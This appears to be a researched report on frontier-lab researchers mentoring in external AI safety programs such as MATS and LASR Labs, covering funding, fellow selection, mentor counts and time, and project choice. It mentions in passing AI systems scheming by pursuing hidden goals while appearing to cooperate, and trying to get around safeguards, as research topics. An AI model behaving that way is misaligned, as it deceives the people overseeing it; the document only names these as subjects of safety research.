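# Frontier lab researchers as mentors in external AI safety programs

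## How external AI safety programs use mentors

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Universities have mostly not taught it, so independent training programs have grown up to fill the gap. A program picks applicants, gives them money and a desk for about three months, and pairs them with a mentor, a working researcher who guides a project. Many mentors work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (here mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). These mentors spend time training people their employer has not hired.

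MATS, in Berkeley and London, is the largest program of this type. LASR Labs, in London, is much smaller and organizes the work differently. Both programs are external because organizations other than frontier labs run them, even when lab staff serve as mentors. Fellows are the people in training, whom MATS used to call scholars. A mentor is the researcher who guides a fellow's project, a role LASR calls supervisor. A lab mentor is a mentor who works for a frontier lab while the cohort runs. This definition can be awkward to apply because researchers change jobs and sometimes hold two. For example, LASR Labs lists one supervisor under both the University of Cambridge and Anthropic.

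### Who runs the programs and who pays

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its initials then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Six weeks into the trial, victor-w (2021) reported in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was providing all of the mentorship. Ryan Kidd, now MATS's co-executive director, was one of about five participants. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, he recalls that the trial had no open applications and drew on nominations from an introductory course.

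By the time of that interview, 446 fellows had gone through the program, and MATS counted more than 100 mentors over its first four years. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, about as many mentors as in those first four years. Some of this is real growth, but some may reflect how mentors are counted, since several can share a project and Kidd had spoken a few months earlier of 50 or 60 mentors lined up for the same summer. MATS has also gone from two cohorts a year to three, with its first autumn cohort scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026 and a winter cohort following in January.

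Researchers apply to be MATS mentors, and a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations rates them. According to Kidd, MATS then adjusts the result by picking some mentors for diversity of approach, because it thinks the committee as a whole may have biases. So the labs' share of mentors depends partly on how many lab employees want to mentor and partly on what the committee considers good research.

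MATS, a US public charity with a British subsidiary, is funded by philanthropy. Before 2024, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists cash gifts totaling about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Roughly 96% of the 2025 total came from two closely linked sources, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Good Ventures Foundation. No frontier lab appears among the cash donors. The labs have given credits and product access, which MATS values at $35,000 from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. These gifts are small relative to MATS's budget. If the labs contribute anything substantial, it is their staff's working time, which the donation list doesn't include.

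LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) was formerly called AI Safety Hub Labs. It is a project of Arcadia Impact, a charity registered in February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* entry. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of MATS, also funds LASR. Its *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* describes a grant of £1,256,600 that covers LASR, an office and community groups, and its *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes a grant of £230,010 for the fellowship alone. LASR Labs named six supervisors for its winter 2026 round. If each took one team of three or four, the cohort had 18 to 24 fellows, at most a fifth of MATS's summer intake.

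### From application to project

An applicant to MATS first chooses among seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, policy or biosecurity. Each track contains streams, which are groups of fellows who work on a shared agenda under one or more mentors.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS selected applicants in three stages. The first was a general application with short written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. In the second, applicants to the empirical track took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding task of three to five hours, and those who passed applied to particular streams. Applicants to other tracks applied to streams directly. In the third stage, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted.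 A matching process then combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' to give each successful applicant a single offer. Kidd put the acceptance rate in a recent round at around 7% of those who applied to streams.

A MATS mentor therefore does something close to hiring before the program starts. LASR, by contrast, selects fellows through a skills assessment and an interview, and matches them to projects only after they arrive. In "week 0", the fellows study a handful of possible projects, debate which ones matter, and state their preferences. LASR then forms teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and the teams have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper.

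| | MATS, winter 2027 | LASR Labs, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April | 13 weeks, 11 January to 9 April |
| Place | Berkeley and London, sometimes remote | London, in person |
| Working unit | Fellows in a stream, under one or more mentors | A team of 3–4 under one supervisor |
| Who selects fellows | Mentors rank applicants after central tests | LASR, by assessment and interview |
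| Expected output | A research plan midway and a talk at the end; often a paper | A submitted paper |
| Stipend | $19,200 | £15,000 |
| Afterwards | Funded extension of 6 to 12 months for most fellows | Many fellows keep working with their supervisors |

One part of MATS, the "megastream", looks more like LASR. Applicants use a single application for mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations. Although MATS is an external program, Anthropic runs the session at the start where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some of the projects and then submit their preferences. From the second week, the researcher who pitched a project is its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones, and other researchers may join as co-mentors.

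### The extension phase

MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for the extension phase, a further 6 to 12 months of funded work. *Frequently asked questions*, published by MATS, states that a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and that about 80% of those who apply get in. Kidd's figure was 75% of all fellows, not just of applicants, and MATS advertised the autumn 2026 cohort with the claim that more than 80% of fellows receive an extension. By these figures, most fellows continue past the initial three months, for a total of nine months or more.

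LASR announces no phase like this. Its fellows are expected to finish a paper before they leave, which is one reason for the fixed teams and the early choice of project. At MATS, a project can be half done in week 12 because the fellow will probably have at least another six months. LASR supervisors therefore have more reason than MATS mentors to favor questions that a team can answer in one season.

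### What the program does and what the mentor does

The program handles nearly everything except research judgement. MATS pays fellows a stipend, covers their travel and housing, provides weekday meals and an office, helps with visas, and gives each fellow a budget for compute (rented computing power and model use for experiments). LASR provides similar support, but with a stipend for living costs instead of housing.

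MATS also employs research managers, who work alongside mentors to track fellows' progress and help with planning. They meet most fellows and mentors every week. The role is loosely defined and can include productivity coaching, career advice, and help with job applications and conference submissions. Fellows in one recent cohort rated the experience 9.4 out of 10 on average, though MATS ran the survey itself and was supporting the respondents. As part of its case for such support, MATS told donors that workshops on research strategy, writing and tools replace teaching that would otherwise take up mentors' time, and that staff help fellows one to one when they get stuck.

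Mentors direct the research. They propose projects or approve the fellow's own idea, choose which results to pursue further, and at the end decide whether to endorse the fellow for an extension. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over 12 weeks, that minimum comes to 12 hours, while a full-time fellow works about 480. Many mentors give more time. The arrangement is based on the idea that a small amount of scarce senior judgement can contribute a lot if others handle the logistics.

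LASR fellows work in teams, so one meeting with a supervisor serves three or four people, and teammates can solve many of each other's smaller problems. The supervisor probably learns less about what each fellow can do alone, which would matter if they later had to write a reference.

### The legal standing of a fellow

MATS does not employ its fellows. Kidd said in the interview that fellows get no W-2, the tax form US employers issue to their employees, that their grants come from a third party, and that MATS does not sign people on "for any type of employment". An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that MATS "itself cannot provide any funding" and that a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, paid a stipend of $14,400. AI Safety Support had philanthropic money for the stipends, including $732,631 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the winter 2023–24 program.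 Fellows who wanted an extension had to secure outside funding midway through the program.

The third party no longer seems to be involved. MATS now says that it provides the stipend, currently $1,600 a week, and arranges funding for extensions. The fellows' status has not changed, since MATS still describes the payments as private grants from a nonprofit to individuals, for independent research and participation in an educational seminar. LASR is less explicit about status, but it also pays a stipend for living expenses, and it supports foreign fellows' visas under a British exchange scheme.

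By default, a fellow with a lab mentor is not an employee or contractor of the lab, though neither program spells this out. The fellow and the lab have no contract unless they make one, so the fellowship itself does not entitle the fellow to internal access, meaning use of the lab's unreleased models, weights, training systems or code. The fellow can count only on public access, through the paid interface open to any customer or through openly released model weights. The fellowship itself also does not bind the fellow to the lab's publication review, in which an employer checks a paper before its staff may release it.

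The mentor's position is different because the mentor remains an employee throughout. The employer's agreement with its staff covers anything the mentor co-writes and any internal result the mentor wants to mention in a meeting. A joint paper can therefore be subject to a lab's rules because of one author, even if the others have signed nothing. In this way, an employer's rules can shape a project that it neither funds nor formally runs. All of this is inferred from how MATS describes its grants, and a lab could change it with a single side agreement.

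### Lab-run fellowships and other programs

A lab-run fellowship removes much of this ambiguity because the lab funds the places and selects the fellows. The main example is the Anthropic Fellows Program. Candidates apply through Anthropic's careers page, as Granted's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellows 2026 Compute Stipend* describes, and Anthropic provides the compute budget. The same researcher could mentor in both kinds of program in the same year. A count of people mentored by Anthropic staff would then mix fellows whom Anthropic selected with people who reached their mentor through MATS. Any estimate of how external programs affect hiring has to separate these two groups.

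Kidd recommends another external program, SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), as one way to gain experience before applying to MATS. LASR names ERA as a similar program that also builds skills for a technical safety career, and it shares a London co-working space with researchers from the Pivotal Research Fellowship. At the start of 2026, Kidd thought that Astra, another external program, was running again.

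How much lab mentors matter depends partly on how many there are, which is harder to establish than it looks from a list of company names because some mentors share projects or have two affiliations. It also depends on how much time they give, which models their fellows can use, and who has to approve a paper. The remaining question is whether fellows get jobs at the labs because of the mentoring or because the programs select people the labs would have hired anyway.

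## Mentor lists: how many mentors work at frontier labs

Lab employees are a sizeable minority of mentors in the programs whose lists allow a count, and no list shows that they are a majority. In August 2026 LASR Labs listed nine supervisors, two to four of whom worked at a frontier lab, depending on how one counts people with two affiliations. MATS appears to have at least 14 lab mentors in its autumn 2026 cohort, 11 of them from Anthropic, but doesn't give the total number of mentors. Fourteen would be about a quarter of the 57 mentors MATS had in summer 2025, or 14% of the 100 it planned for summer 2026.

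Advertisements for the programs can give a stronger impression of frontier lab involvement. MATS's call for winter 2027 lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among its mentors' employers, ahead of Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Its call for winter 2026 listed Sam Bowman, who leads a research group at Anthropic, as the first mentor. Any program would put its best-known names first, so the order is weak evidence of how many mentors work at frontier labs.

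### Counting rules

The counts use each mentor's employer during the cohort, so an old list can give wrong numbers. Of the 11 Anthropic mentors on MATS's list, Nicholas Carlini came from Google DeepMind and Stephen McAleer from OpenAI. An out-of-date list would count them under their former labs, but the total across labs would stay the same. Fabien Roger came to Anthropic from Redwood Research, which is not a frontier lab, so an old list would leave him out of the total.

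Mentors with two affiliations are harder to count. Bowman is an associate professor at New York University, but he is on leave, so he counts fully for Anthropic. LASR lists two supervisors with two affiliations each and doesn't explain why: Dmitrii Krasheninnikov (University of Cambridge and Anthropic) and Stefan Heimersheim (the nonprofit FAR.AI and Google DeepMind). They may split their week between both organizations, or they may have changed jobs between cohorts. The low count below leaves these two out, and the high count includes them.

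Each co-mentor counts as one person, even when several guide the same project. MATS has sometimes treated two people who shared fellows as a single mentor, as in its winter 2024–25 figures on fellows per mentor. That method would give a lower count for a group that often co-mentors, as Anthropic's does.

Staff of nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do not count as lab mentors, even if they work closely with the labs.

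The counts cover MATS and LASR separately because adding lists from several programs would count some people more than once. For example, Gary Abel, chief scientist of Fourth Eon Biosecurity, has mentored for MATS, SPAR, ERA and a Coefficient Giving program, according to his biography in MATS's mentor directory.

### The counts

| Cohort or list | Date | Lab mentors | All mentors | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
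| MATS, winter 2024–25 | Winter 2024–25 | No breakdown by employer | 38 | Unknown |
| MATS, summer 2025 | June–August 2025 | No breakdown by employer | 57 | Unknown |
| MATS, summer 2026 | June–August 2026 | No breakdown by employer | 100 (planned) | Unknown |
| MATS, autumn 2026 (probable cohort) | 28 September–4 December 2026 | At least 14: 11 Anthropic, 3 or more Google DeepMind | No total | Unknown |
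| LASR Labs, winter 2026 | Early 2026 | 0–2 of the three whose employers LASR later gave | 6 | Unknown |
| LASR Labs, current and previous cohorts | Named in August 2026 | 2–4 | 9 named, list incomplete | 22–44% of those named |

The figure of 11 comes from MATS's *Anthropic*, the web page for a stream whose mentors all work at Anthropic. The page does not give a cohort date, but the list most likely belongs to the autumn 2026 cohort. The page's wording closely matches the description of the "Anthropic Stream" in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, whereas for summer 2026 MATS placed Anthropic's mentors in the megastream with those of other organizations. MATS has the same 11 names at a second web address, so it may use the list for more than one cohort.

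Google DeepMind's mentors are harder to count. In the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models, MATS describes at least three autumn streams as belonging to a Google DeepMind group. Each stream needs at least one mentor, so adding these to Anthropic's 11 gives a minimum of 14. The total is probably higher, since a stream can have several mentors and MATS also lists OpenAI among the organizations that supply them.

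All of these lab streams are in the empirical track, the largest of the seven. In the autumn program's other tracks, fellows can work on AI forecasting, pandemic modelling, or protective equipment against engineered pathogens, mostly with people from nonprofits and universities. MATS ran its biosecurity and founding tracks for the first time that autumn. New tracks like these could lower the labs' share of all mentors even if the number of lab mentors stayed the same. Lab researchers would still mentor many of the streams available to an applicant interested in experiments on language models.

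*D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, an unsigned analysis of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort, includes a partial list of streams. The analysis is not on MATS's website, and its origin is unconfirmed. It covers the 25 streams that each ranked at least five applicants, but doesn't give their mentors' employers. One stream is labelled "Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream", and another belongs to Arthur Conmy, who works at DeepMind according to The Cognitive Revolution. At least two of the 25 streams (8%), and probably more, therefore have mentors at frontier labs.

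However, counting by stream understates the megastream, which counts the same as a stream with one mentor even though dozens of researchers pitched projects in it. Counting everyone who pitched would overstate it, because some projects may attract no fellows.

LASR Labs' August 2026 post lists nine supervisors. Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski are listed at Google DeepMind, while Heimersheim and Krasheninnikov each have two affiliations, one of them a frontier lab. Three others work at UK AISI, one at Apollo Research, and one at Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs LASR. None are from OpenAI. UK AISI has more supervisors on the list than Google DeepMind if people with two affiliations are excluded, and the same number if they are included.

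LASR introduces these names with "include" and combines at least two cohorts, so the 22–44% range describes only the people it chose to name, not any single round. LASR Labs did publish a complete list of its six supervisors for winter 2026, but without their employers. Three of the six also appear in the August post: Heimersheim, Krasheninnikov and David Africa of UK AISI. Their affiliations in that post may differ from those they held during the winter round.

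In both posts, LASR says its supervisors usually come from Google DeepMind, UK AISI and top British universities, and in August it added Apollo. But of the people named in August, only Krasheninnikov has a university affiliation. Location probably explains much of the contrast with MATS. LASR works in person in London, where Google DeepMind and UK AISI have their main offices, while MATS's Anthropic stream is based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

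### Shares of mentors and shares of places

The share of mentors who work at frontier labs can be a poor guide to the share of fellows they train. For example, MATS (2025) planned for Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to take about eight fellows into the summer 2026 research phase. He would be 1% of the planned 100 mentors but would supervise almost 7% of the planned 120 fellows. These figures are plans from before the cohort started, and the final numbers may differ.

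A lab's share of mentors can also be larger than its share of places. If 11 mentors from one lab shared projects and guided eight fellows between them, they would be 11% of the mentors, with the same 7% of places. MATS does not give the number of fellows in the Anthropic stream, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's share of places is larger or smaller than its share of mentors.

Nanda's total over the years is also large. For summer 2026, MATS reported that he had worked with about 60 of its fellows in all. Around the same time, 446 people had gone through the program, which would make his share about 13%. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the 60 could include people who did only the online exploration phase at the start of his stream. That phase takes about 32 people, most of whom do not continue.

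The average number of fellows per MATS mentor has fallen. It was about 2.0 in winter 2024–25 (77 fellows and 38 mentors) and about 1.7 in summer 2025 (98 fellows and 57 mentors), and would be 1.2 under the plans for summer 2026. More co-mentoring or a change in whom MATS counts as a mentor could explain the decline. In either case, a given percentage of mentors in 2026 may not be comparable to the same percentage in 2024.

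MATS also distributes fellows unevenly among mentors, so averages can mislead. In winter 2024–25 there were two fellows per mentor on average, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others because large streams contain more of the fellows. The problem is smaller at LASR. If every supervisor takes one team, the share of supervisors who work at labs will be close to the share of places they supervise.

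### How MATS chooses its mentors

After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to create an advisory board for mentor selection, make its research portfolio less dominated by interpretability, and give more support to mentors in AI governance. A year later, a MATS post written mainly by Daniel Filan described how the new selection process worked for winter 2024–25. The 87 people who applied to mentor asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept 80 fellows.

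MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and used the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each advisor rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in fields the advisor knew, and could recommend how many fellows each applicant should have. Advisors also reported their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings.

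MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, then chose some from those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It also used ratings from research managers and former fellows to decide how many fellows to offer returning mentors. MATS expected to follow nearly the same process for summer 2025, when 115 people applied. The committee has since grown to the 20 to 40 members Kidd described.

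It is unclear whether this process favors lab staff. MATS accepted about 44% of applicants in winter 2024–25, but it has not published separate acceptance rates for lab employees and other applicants. Even if lab employees were accepted at a higher rate, the reason might be that they were stronger applicants.

The committee's membership suggests that lab staff could not have controlled the ratings by themselves. Ten of the 12 advisors agreed to have their names published, and two of those ten, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Nanda at Google DeepMind, worked at frontier labs. The other two advisors remain anonymous, so lab employees made up between two and four of the 12. The same ten also advised for summer 2025, when MATS named five more advisors, none of whom is known to work at a lab.

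Perez and Nanda are also mentors, which creates a possible conflict of interest. MATS disregards advisors' ratings of themselves, but its account does not make clear how it handles their ratings of close colleagues. High ratings help an applicant become a mentor and then help determine how many fellows that mentor gets. If the committee did favor the labs, this would therefore affect the number of fellows with lab mentors more than the number of lab mentors.

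The diversity adjustment could work against such a lean. MATS wrote that it chose some lower-rated applicants partly to counter "potential lingering biases" among the advisors, and Kidd expressed a similar worry about the committee's biases. But neither statement identifies the labs as the beneficiaries, and the biases could equally concern research fields or views about how dangerous AI is.

Reputation also plays some part. MATS accepted one late applicant, after it had expected to finish the allocation, because the person was very prominent in the field. Researchers at frontier labs often have widely read papers and well-known colleagues, so a system that relies on expert opinion could help them even if no advisor considers their employer. This is an inference from how the system works, and one late admission is weak evidence.

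One commenter on the post objected that outsiders could not audit the process from summary statistics about the advisors, and asked for their names. MATS answered that anonymity encourages honest ratings, as in academic peer review, but later published the ten advisors' names with their consent. The individual ratings remain private.

### The mix of research areas

MATS has published a breakdown by research area, but not by employer, for winter 2024–25. In the table below, "oversight and control" covers ways to supervise AI systems and to prevent harm even if a system tries to get around its safeguards. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave. "Agency" covers more theoretical work on how agents pursue goals and cooperate.

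| Research area | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

The table covers 86 applicants, one fewer than the total MATS gives, which makes little difference to the rates. Applicants in oversight and control were about twice as likely to succeed as those in interpretability. The advisors do not seem to have simply favored their own fields, since six of the 12 worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). MATS's earlier decision to reduce its emphasis on interpretability may explain part of the gap.

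The interpretability mentors who got in averaged about 2.6 fellows each, more than mentors in any other area. Governance mentors averaged about 1.3. As a result, interpretability had 18% of mentors but 23% of fellows, while governance had 16% of mentors and 10% of fellows.

Anthropic's mentors work mostly in the areas with the highest acceptance rates. MATS labels nine of the 11 with "AI Control and Monitoring", five with evaluations, three with interpretability and none with governance (mentors can have several labels). If the committee's preferences have stayed the same since 2024, they would help applicants who share Anthropic's research interests. They would also help researchers at Redwood, a nonprofit whose own MATS stream is about control, so preferring these topics is not the same as preferring lab employees.

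## Program descriptions and mentor surveys: time and choice of project

At MATS, a committee helps decide who mentors, but the mentors have more influence over what fellows work on. In most streams with lab mentors, fellows choose among projects the mentors offer. They then get an hour or two of guidance a week, often in group meetings. It is much less clear how the labs treat this time, for instance whether they count it as part of the mentor's job.

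### How the lab-mentored streams run

The Anthropic stream follows the same steps as the summer 2026 megastream: a shared application, a pitch session, about a week of trials, and a project starting in week 2. Whoever pitched the project is its primary mentor. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. MATS describes the ideal fellow as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

Fellows ask the primary mentor for feedback by default. Everyone on the project meets weekly, and on some projects the fellows also meet daily without a mentor. Co-mentors attend when needed, though MATS notes that some are as involved as the primary mentor. The trial period takes up about a tenth of the 10-week autumn 2026 program, but finding out in week 5 that a project can't work would waste more time.

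The megastream had a wider group of mentors, including researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI, and applicants could name those they especially wanted. A fellow could therefore attend a session run by Anthropic and then work with someone at Redwood. MATS's description of the autumn session doesn't mention pitches from other organizations. Some may still have taken part, but autumn fellows probably had a narrower choice.

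Google DeepMind's stream in London assigns projects using fellows' rankings, according to MATS's *Google DeepMind*. Shortly before the program starts, the organizers share a list of projects, each with a primary mentor. Fellows read the relevant papers, question the mentors and talk to each other. They then rank the projects and can name preferred mentors or teammates. The organizers look for the allocation that best satisfies everyone's preferences, and fellows should expect to work in teams of two or three. MATS lists 22 sample projects but doesn't mention fellows proposing their own. Most of the samples are about scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

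Neel Nanda's stream starts months earlier, and he selects people in stages. In his 2025 instructions, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). About 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week online phase. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, gives the dates of this phase for summer 2026 as 2 February to 6 March. Participants spend the first three weeks preparing part-time through reading, talks and small projects, and the last two on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then selects about eight people for the in-person phase, largely based on the sprint results.

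The eight people selected spend 12 weeks in person writing papers in pairs. In winter 2023–24, when 10 of 30 people were selected, the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. Nanda's fellows can therefore arrive with a partner, a topic and two weeks of results, while fellows in the Anthropic stream hear project pitches only after they arrive. People who aren't selected may still benefit. Nanda reported that in summer 2025 five of them found other MATS mentors and that he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

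Arthur Conmy's stream is less formal. He talks through project ideas with fellows, and he interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. He seems to have moved recently from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and he counts as a lab mentor at either. MATS's newer page for his stream, *Arthur Conmy*, lists him at Anthropic. MATS's earlier page, also titled *Arthur Conmy*, lists him at Google DeepMind, as does his own website, where the list of papers was updated on 2 June 2026.

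### Mentor hours and fellow hours

MATS's minimum of one hour a week with a mentor comes to 12 mentor hours for 480 fellow hours over 12 weeks, a ratio of 1 to 40. The ratio is the same in the 10-week autumn program, with 10 mentor hours for 400 fellow hours.

This ratio applies when a mentor meets one fellow alone. When fellows share meetings, the mentor's time per fellow falls, but each fellow may spend just as long in meetings. The table includes only scheduled meetings. Conmy schedules one hour of group meetings a week, and the row for his stream assumes four fellows because MATS doesn't give a number. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, and the table assumes four pairs.

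| Arrangement over 12 weeks | Mentor hours | Fellow hours | Ratio | Meeting hours per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS minimum, one fellow alone | 12 | 480 | 1 to 40 | 12 |
| Conmy, if four fellows share the meeting | 12 | 1,920 | 1 to 160 | 12 |
| Nanda, four pairs | 72 | 3,840 | 1 to 53 | 18 |

Nanda's fellows get 50% more meeting time than the minimum, even though he spends less time per fellow than a mentor who meets one fellow alone. His scheduled meetings take six hours a week. In the Anthropic stream, by contrast, if a co-mentor joins a project's weekly meeting, the mentor hours double but the fellows get no extra meeting time.

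Mentors also spend time on messages, drafts and unscheduled calls. Conmy's earlier page lists both frequent extra check-in meetings and help with research obstacles between meetings. Selecting fellows takes time too. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so the most selective mentor had about 38 applicants for every fellow accepted. At Ethan Perez's suggestion, MATS hired a testing company to check applicants' programming skills, which saved mentors some of this work.

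Fellows' estimates suggest that most mentors give more than the minimum. In a survey at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, and the average was three. For a 40-hour week, these are ratios of 1 to 20 and about 1 to 13. The average is probably higher because a few mentors gave much more time than the rest. However, fellows estimated the time they received, so a one-hour meeting with three fellows may count as three hours.

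The fellows' comments varied widely. One described a mentor who read updates daily and sent new ideas several times a week. Another, who worked remotely, had one 20- to 30-minute meeting a week near the end and almost no help by message. MATS did not report which of these mentors worked at labs, so the survey can't show whether lab mentors give more or less time than others.

The meeting schedules do not show a clear difference either. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies neural networks mathematically, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two to three hours is not uncommon. But ARC has fellows work in its offices, where they typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. MATS mentions no such arrangement for the Anthropic or Google DeepMind streams. Fellows in those streams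 may miss out on casual conversations more than on meetings.

MATS's research managers help mentors handle more fellows. The role grew out of a trial in autumn 2023, in which a MATS employee asked each of Perez's fellows every week about progress, obstacles and computing needs, then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the summaries provided "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS then extended the system to most mentors, but those in the next cohort reported a smaller benefit: a median gain of four productive hours over ten weeks.

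### What is known about employers' rules

MATS's descriptions of the lab streams don't cover whether mentoring counts as work, needs a manager's approval or happens in free time. No public policy from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI on mentoring in external programs was found either. Relevant rules may still exist, since companies often deal with outside activities in employment contracts or general codes of conduct, which could apply to mentoring without mentioning it.

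Indirect evidence suggests that managers at Anthropic at least approve of the mentoring. Anthropic runs the pitch session, its mentors share infrastructure, and MATS lists the company's Alignment Science team among the research groups that work with fellows. Several mentors, including Perez, Samuel Marks and Sara Price, lead teams. It would be hard to organize all this without the company's knowledge. But this evidence doesn't show whether mentoring replaces other duties or is added to a full week's work.

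The evidence about Nanda is less clear. He leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and most events in his online phase take place between 5 and 8 p.m. UK time, largely after office hours in London. This may mean that he mentors in his free time, but the schedule also suits participants in America, and he may not attend every event. MATS's *Neel Nanda* includes the joke that he has "spent far too much time having MATS scholars", but doesn't specify whether this was his own time or Google DeepMind's.

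Some lab mentors treat fellows' projects as part of their own research. Conmy's earlier page credits him with leading two research projects through MATS, and Anthropic's Joe Benton includes MATS collaborations among his recent projects. If fellows' papers add to a mentor's research record, an employer has some reason to treat the mentoring as work. This is an inference about incentives, and neither researcher has confirmed that his employer treats mentoring this way.

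It is also unclear whether MATS pays mentors, or whether the labs allow their staff to accept payment. If mentoring is part of the job, MATS's survey data can be used to estimate the value of the labs' staff time. The winter 2023–24 mentors' answers about research management implied that they valued their time at about $690 an hour on average. At that rate, 12 hours of mentoring would be worth about $8,300, and Nanda's 72 hours of scheduled meetings about $50,000, half the value of the product access that Google gave MATS in 2025. The hourly figure comes from a few people's guesses, so it supports only a rough comparison.

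### What mentors said about motives and costs

The most detailed evidence about mentors' motives is MATS's survey of its winter 2023–24 mentors. MATS asked them why they had wanted to mentor, what they got out of it, and how they would otherwise have spent the winter. The cohort had 23 mentors by one of MATS's counts and 20 by another. Several of the published percentages are consistent with 19 responses, so a single mentor could change a result by about five percentage points.

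The most common benefits for mentors were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. These largely matched what mentors had hoped for, except that many fewer found that the program had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who expected too much from a ten-week program.

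Mentors estimated that their mentoring skills had improved by 18% on average. One mentor planned to take two or three interns that summer and thought that without MATS they might have felt confident taking only one or two. Another wrote that a project on interpretability benchmarks would not have happened otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who had also mentored in the previous cohort, said that it had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda.

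Mentoring also took time away from research. For 74% of respondents, it competed for time with the projects they pursued outside MATS, and 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they couldn't get to during the program. Almost all (95%) expected that taking one more fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% expected it would leave them less time for their other fellows. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at an average of 8.2 out of 10.

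These answers are consistent with mentors liking the work but giving up research time to do it. If lab mentors responded like the others, mentoring probably slowed their employers' internal projects somewhat, whatever the formal rules were. But MATS did not separate the answers by employer. Respondents also had some reason to be positive, since MATS ran the survey and would decide whether to invite them back. MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparable mentor survey for a later cohort, and the Anthropic stream's shared system may have changed both the drawbacks and the benefits of mentoring.

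### Do lab mentors steer the field?

If mentors propose the projects and many mentors work at labs, lab employees help choose what a good share of new researchers study. An extension can keep a fellow on the same topic for up to another year, and the resulting paper may shape which jobs they get. In 2024, when MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it warned more generally that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the makeup of the field.

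Ryan Kidd described the same worry to Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety. When MATS received funding for 60 places, Kidd feared "serious repercussions from steering the field in the wrong direction". He was not talking about labs in particular. The concern about labs also depends on whether their employees favor different topics from other experts, or favor them for worse reasons.

The topics overlap with the companies' needs. The Anthropic stream covers experiments on large language models, the kind of system Anthropic sells, and the suggested topics include constitutional classifiers, a safeguard that Anthropic developed. A fellow who wanted to study how governments should restrain AI companies would need a different stream. But researchers at nonprofits also work on language models and AI control, so this overlap doesn't show that the lab caused the choice of topics.

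Influence by lab employees is also different from direction by the labs. Conmy's two MATS pages list the same three research interests and nearly the same requirements for fellows, although one gives his employer as Google DeepMind and the other as Anthropic. This suggests that the agenda is his own and moved with him, but the evidence is weak because MATS may have updated his biography without revising the rest. Still, the stream descriptions contain no sign of a lab telling its mentors which projects to offer. Labs could influence projects indirectly, for example by hiring researchers with certain interests or by reviewing publications.

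One reply to the objection is that fellows can propose their own projects. The table compares how this works in several streams, including some outside the labs.

| Stream | Source of project ideas | How a fellow gets a project |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers pitch; fellows may pitch | About a week of trials, then preferences |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors' list | Ranked choices, then allocation |
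| Nanda | Participants choose; Nanda suggests problems | Sprint in pairs, then selection |
| Conmy | Discussion with the mentor | Discussion with the mentor |
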